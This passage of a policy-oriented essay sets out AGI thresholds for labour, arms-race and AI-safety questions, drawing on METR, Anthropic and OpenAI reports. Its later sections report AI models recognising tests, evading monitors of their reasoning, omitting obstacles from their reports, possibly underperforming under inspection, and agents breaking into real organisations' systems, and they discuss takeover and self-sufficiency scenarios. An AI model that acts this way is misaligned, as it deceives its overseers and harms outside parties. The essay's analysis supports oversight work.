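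Jobs can also disappear when no machine can do them. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* observes that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did, so human-level ability may be irrelevant to how far it replaces them. Websites that couldn't do a travel agent's job still took much of travel agents' business, because customers did part of the work themselves. A call centre could also shrink if an insurer used AI to write clearer letters, so that fewer people needed to ring. None of the definitions of AGI would cover this, because nobody would have built a machine that can answer the calls.

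### A threshold for the call centres

The minister can base her definition on how fast the need for human work falls. Suppose a fifth of the region's 6,000 call-centre workers leave voluntarily each year, so employers normally hire 1,200 replacements. If AI reduces the human work by 10 per cent a year, employers need 600 fewer people. They can hire 600 instead of 1,200 without dismissing anyone, but half of the openings for school-leavers disappear. Layoffs become unavoidable only when the work falls by more than 20 per cent a year.

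This gives her two thresholds, each tied to a decision. When hiring drops well below its usual level, she should help young people train for something else. When the amount of work is about to fall faster than people leave, she should prepare for redundancies. She can use trials like Ng's and figures on the cost of checking to forecast these changes a year or two in advance, then check the forecasts against employers' records of hours and vacancies. A system could push the region past both thresholds even if it couldn't wash a dish, learn a card game or do any job except answering calls.

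## Definitions for questions about arms races and misaligned goals

The labour minister's figures on hiring and vacancies would be of little use to a defence official, who wants to know whether a foreign state or company is about to gain a lead that his country couldn't make up. An official responsible for AI safety worries about machines that pursue aims nobody gave them. Both officials need a threshold for AGI, but neither has much reason to use the one that suits call centres.

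### What would give a lasting lead

A system that planned battles better than any general staff would help only a state with the aircraft, ammunition and trained crews to carry out its plans. One that could break into almost any computer would be useful at once, because a state could use it to steal a rival's secrets or shut down the rival's power grid. But defenders could use a similar system to find and repair the same weaknesses, and the attacker's advantage might end once those were repaired.

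Automated AI research is the strongest candidate, because its owner could use it to build better systems for planning and hacking. Suppose Company A automates enough of its research to double its rate of progress, and Company B is six months behind. Six months later B reaches the same point and doubles its rate too. B then stays six months behind, but A now achieves in six months what used to take a year:

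gap in ability = delay × rate of progress = 6 months × 2 = 12 months of progress at the old rate

Automation therefore makes each month of A's lead a bigger advantage, without increasing the number of months. The lead would become permanent only if A used it to stop B from catching up, for instance by sabotaging B's computers.

B could also catch up by learning A's methods. People who regard AI as a normal technology expect this, because hundreds of thousands of specialists work in the field and know-how spreads quickly between countries. Theft would be faster. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, say that if a company trained an AI able to replace its researchers in the near future, China could probably steal the recipe for it. A lead of some months is therefore more plausible than a permanent one, though it may be long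 enough for an aggressive state.

### Why rivals' beliefs matter as much as the facts

The defence minister has to decide whether to race before he knows how far ahead his rivals are. Let *p* be the chance that a rival is close to a decisive lead, *L* the loss that his country would avoid by keeping up, and *c* the cost of racing, including the accidents that haste makes more likely. He should race when

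p × L > c

If *L* is 100 and *c* is 20, he should race once *p* is above 20 per cent. An announcement that raises his estimate from 10 to 30 per cent will make him race, even if the company behind it has built nothing new. His rivals then see his country racing and raise their own estimates. Something like this happened around 1960, when the United States built missiles faster partly because many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. In fact, the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States.

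Vague announcements are especially risky because each listener decides what they mean. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* notes that companies are racing "to AGI" although the term is no better defined than before. Its scale counts some language models from 2024 as weak AGI but gives no current examples of full AGI, which can do nearly all intellectual work at or above the level of top experts. When Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang said in September that AGI had arrived, a customer could assume they meant something like weak AGI, but a cautious general had to consider that they meant full AGI. It is hard to know whether any government reacted this way. A company could reduce the risk by naming the ability it has measured and publishing the score.

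Precise figures can alarm rivals too. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. While METR was still collecting its evidence, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, and that Huang and President Trump opposed it. A rival who looks only at METR's figure has a reason to hurry, though one who trusts Amodei has a reason to wait for an agreement. Both can at least learn from the figure how large the change may be, which they can't learn from the word "AGI".

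### Thresholds for automated research

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an "automated coder" as an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company, if it had to choose between them, would keep the AI and dismiss its human programmers. The programmers may still have useful work to do when an AI meets this threshold, though people could easily assume otherwise. Suppose the programmers and the AI together produce 100 units of software a month, while the AI alone would produce 60 and the programmers alone 50. The company would keep the AI if it had to choose, so the AI meets the threshold, but dismissing the programmers would reduce output by 40 per cent.

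The same forecasters similarly define a "superhuman AI researcher" as one good enough that a company would rather rely on such AIs alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

No company has to make these choices, so the forecasters need proxies. They started with METR's time horizons. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He kept the criterion and changed only his estimate of how to recognise when it is met, so he did not move the goalpost. By August the group doubted that any particular horizon would be an adequate proxy. It now prefers to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. If they work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. The forecasters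 project when the gain will reach the level of an automated coder by assuming that it keeps doubling at the same rate.

AI companies also measure automation themselves. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

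OpenAI instead sorts its models into risk levels, of which High and Critical are the most serious. On 17 November 2026 it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, a safety document for two new models. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets the High threshold for self-improvement. In the 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI described that threshold as help equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, which is far less than a superhuman AI researcher would provide. Critical cyber ability meant, roughly, that a model could attack well-defended systems without human help.

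| Threshold or measure | Latest reading | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Even chance by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | Nobody, since it is a forecast |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 (Lifland and colleagues, November 2026) | Nobody, since it is a forecast |
| Share of research led by Claude | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Rate of improvement in Anthropic's models | 1.9 times the rate before October 2025 | METR, from Anthropic's data |
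| High level for AI self-improvement | GPT-6.2 Astra meets it | OpenAI |
| Critical level for cybersecurity | GPT-6.2 Astra meets it | OpenAI |

The 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined test results for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR found that Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmark scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

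Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. A simple calculation gives the same figure, since the rate is 0.9 above normal and AI accounts for 80 per cent of that:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

Even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance by November. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Their separate methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They say they published quickly and may have made mistakes.

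The forecast depends heavily on METR's figure, which is less certain than it looks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. With 1.4, the same calculation would put AI's contribution at about 1.3. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and ten points on the index may not represent as much progress at the top as at the bottom. AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research, but a defence minister can't tell from this evidence whether the threshold is one year away or three.

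Surveys of staff give much larger numbers. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. They may have overestimated. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May, it criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and pointed to its own research on how badly people judge such effects. But the employees could be right and progress still only double. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and does nothing for the other half, such as waiting for long experiments to finish, then

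overall speed = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

An office that counted only the time its staff spent writing code would badly overestimate how fast its research was moving.

### What an outsider could verify

If two rivals agree to stay below a threshold, each has to be able to check that the other is doing so. The automated coder is a poor choice of threshold because its definition depends on what a company would prefer. Inspectors could test that preference by giving the same projects to engineers without AI and to AI without engineers, but the company would have to pay for the test and let the inspectors choose the projects.

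Testing the models that a company sells isn't enough either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi explains that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Sarma and colleagues had warned that outsiders inferring automation from indirect signs would be far less reliable than monitors inside the companies. They also expected companies to be reluctant to share such data unless others did too, for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulation.

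Anthropic gave METR inside access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. That is a serious reason, because publishing the evidence might speed up the race that an agreement is meant to slow. Inspectors could instead see everything and publish only whether a company had crossed the line, though rivals would then have to trust the inspectors. METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, but it enters by invitation, and an agreement would need inspectors whom a company couldn't turn away.

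Even limited access was useful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and KSL reports METR's finding that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further and said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish stressed another of METR's conclusions, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. A second opinion on Anthropic's thresholds is more valuable because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and so had reasons to appear both fast and safe.

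Inspectors could test for the Critical cyber level with exercises on isolated computers, provided that the company gave them a version of the model without its safeguards. A success would prove that the model had the ability, but a failure would be much weaker evidence that the company had no such model, because the tested model might detect the test and underperform, or the company might have a better one that it hadn't declared.

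OpenAI has proposed a simpler measure. thezvi, in *AI #196*, reports that the company published how the perplexity of its models had improved over time, asked others to do the same, and suggested using it to pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually follow the probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

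A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Inspectors could calculate this in an afternoon on text they had kept secret. But OpenAI's measure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The models that suddenly did well on the ARC puzzles in 2024 owed much of their improvement to later training in reasoning, which a limit on perplexity would have missed. Perplexity is the easiest of these measures to verify, but it is one of the least informative about a dangerous lead. An audit like METR's, with compulsory access and fewer redactions, looks like the best basis for an agreement at present.

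### What makes a system with the wrong aims dangerous

A system has misaligned goals if it pursues something that its makers and users didn't intend. Many such systems are harmless. A cleaning robot that pushes dust under the carpet to get a better score is misaligned, but its owner will notice and fix it.

A system is more dangerous if it can pursue an aim through a long task, because it can then take steps that each look innocent on their own. METR's time horizons measure part of this ability. A system is also more dangerous if it can recognise its situation, especially whether it is being tested or in real use, because it could then behave well in every test and misbehave only in real use.

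OpenAI's own tests, as quoted by thezvi, suggest that this second ability is increasing. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It did about as well as the older model on most alignment tests, although it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The similar results are less reassuring if the newer model recognises tests more often, because good behaviour in a recognised test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

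It also matters whether a system acts beyond its authority. If a system with a bad plan asks permission first, someone can refuse. And a system that can survive without human help could cause human extinction.

None of these properties requires the general competence of a person. Clerk, the imaginary office system, can't learn a card game in an afternoon, but it can work unsupervised for a week, long enough to ruin a company's accounts. A machine as general as a person would be much safer if it reliably stopped whenever somebody told it to. The safety official would therefore learn little from being told that a system is AGI, and more from being told how it behaves when it could exceed its permissions.

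### Cotra's self-sufficient AI population

Cotra's threshold for the worst of these outcomes is a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots and power supply, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

To do this, the systems would have to repair the buildings and power lines that keep them running. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. When they ran short of a material, they would have to find a substitute, which would eventually require scientific discoveries that people haven't made.

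Cotra draws the line here because AI systems that killed everyone before they reached it would soon stop working too. The threshold depends on what people have handed over to AI as well as on what the systems could do. If AI could run every power station but humans still ran them, the AI population might not be self-sufficient. Cotra regards this dependence on adoption as an advantage, because she expects companies in the AI supply chain to automate their work as soon as they can, and anyone who expects otherwise disagrees with her about something important in the future.

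At the start of 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She expected many people who say that AGI is already here to find this absurd. The definition is useful partly because it can reveal such disagreements, as when two people both say "AGI is close" but one expects robots to run the chip industry by 2036 and the other expects better office software.

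Nobody can test the threshold directly, but inspectors could test parts of it by recording how long a data centre, a power station and a chip factory each run before a person has to step in. A single gap would mean failure, because a population that could do everything except make the lenses for its chip-making machines would eventually run out of chips. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, a few humans help, and nobody is sure whether the humans are still necessary.

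The main objection is that this threshold, though meaningful, comes too late to serve as a warning. Until AI systems reach it, they need people, who can still switch them off or refuse to maintain them. Once the systems pass it, people lose that protection.

Cotra largely accepts this. She says AI systems could take control of the world while they still depended on humans for physical work, or could manipulate and coerce people into building what they need. She therefore wants safeguards introduced before AI is self-sufficient. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in November that AI was on course for very rapid progress, with a potential takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. That is much sooner than Cotra's dates, but it doesn't contradict them, because hers are for when AI could survive without humans, which could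 come after a takeover.

Her threshold is more useful as an endpoint to work backwards from. If a misaligned system would eventually need to survive alone, she suggests asking what it would do first and watching for those steps. Automated research is an obvious one. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. On that view, the defence minister and the safety official should both watch for automated research as an early indicator, although they fear different things.

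### Harm that has already happened

AI agents can cause some harms without being self-sufficient or automating research. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's *Featured Research* lists its August investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated.

OpenAI needed to know whether its agents would stay inside the test environment. Two months after the break-in, Brockman and Huang said that AGI had arrived, but settling that broader question wouldn't have helped Hugging Face.

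Anthropic disclosed similar cases in the same month. Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. These cases are weak evidence of misaligned goals, because a model given poorly specified limits may exceed them while trying to do what its makers asked. A researcher testing for misaligned goals should first set aside the cases that faulty limits explain, but a regulator who wants to prevent break-ins should count them, because the cause made no difference to the victims.

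A threshold for this harm has to take account of how widely companies use a system:

expected incidents = number of runs × chance of a serious unauthorised action in each run

If the chance of an incident is one in 100,000 per run and customers start ten million runs a day, the regulator should expect about 100 incidents a day. A new version with one-fifth the chance per run would cause twice as many incidents as the old one if people used it ten times as much. Tests alone can't establish the chance per run when models recognise tests, so the regulator would also need records of what agents do in ordinary use.

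### One system and three questions

The answers to these questions can differ widely, as GPT-6.2 Astra shows. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI advertises the model for professional work. In the table, "measured" means that someone, possibly OpenAI, ran tests and reported the results. "Claimed" means that OpenAI has given a verdict or description that outsiders would need more evidence to confirm.

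| Question | Measured | Claimed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour: can it replace people in whole jobs? | Only for OpenAI's agents in October, before this model's release: 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks finished alone | Professional work that matches industry standards | Its success in a whole job, and the cost of checking its work |
| Arms race: could it give its owner a lasting lead? | OpenAI's tests of hacking and research skills | Critical for cybersecurity and High for self-improvement | How much it speeds up OpenAI's research, and how soon rivals could match it |
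| Misaligned goals: would it do serious harm that nobody asked for? | More signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and more omitted obstacles in its reports | OpenAI's strongest safeguards so far | How often it exceeds its authority in ordinary use, and what it does when it detects no test |
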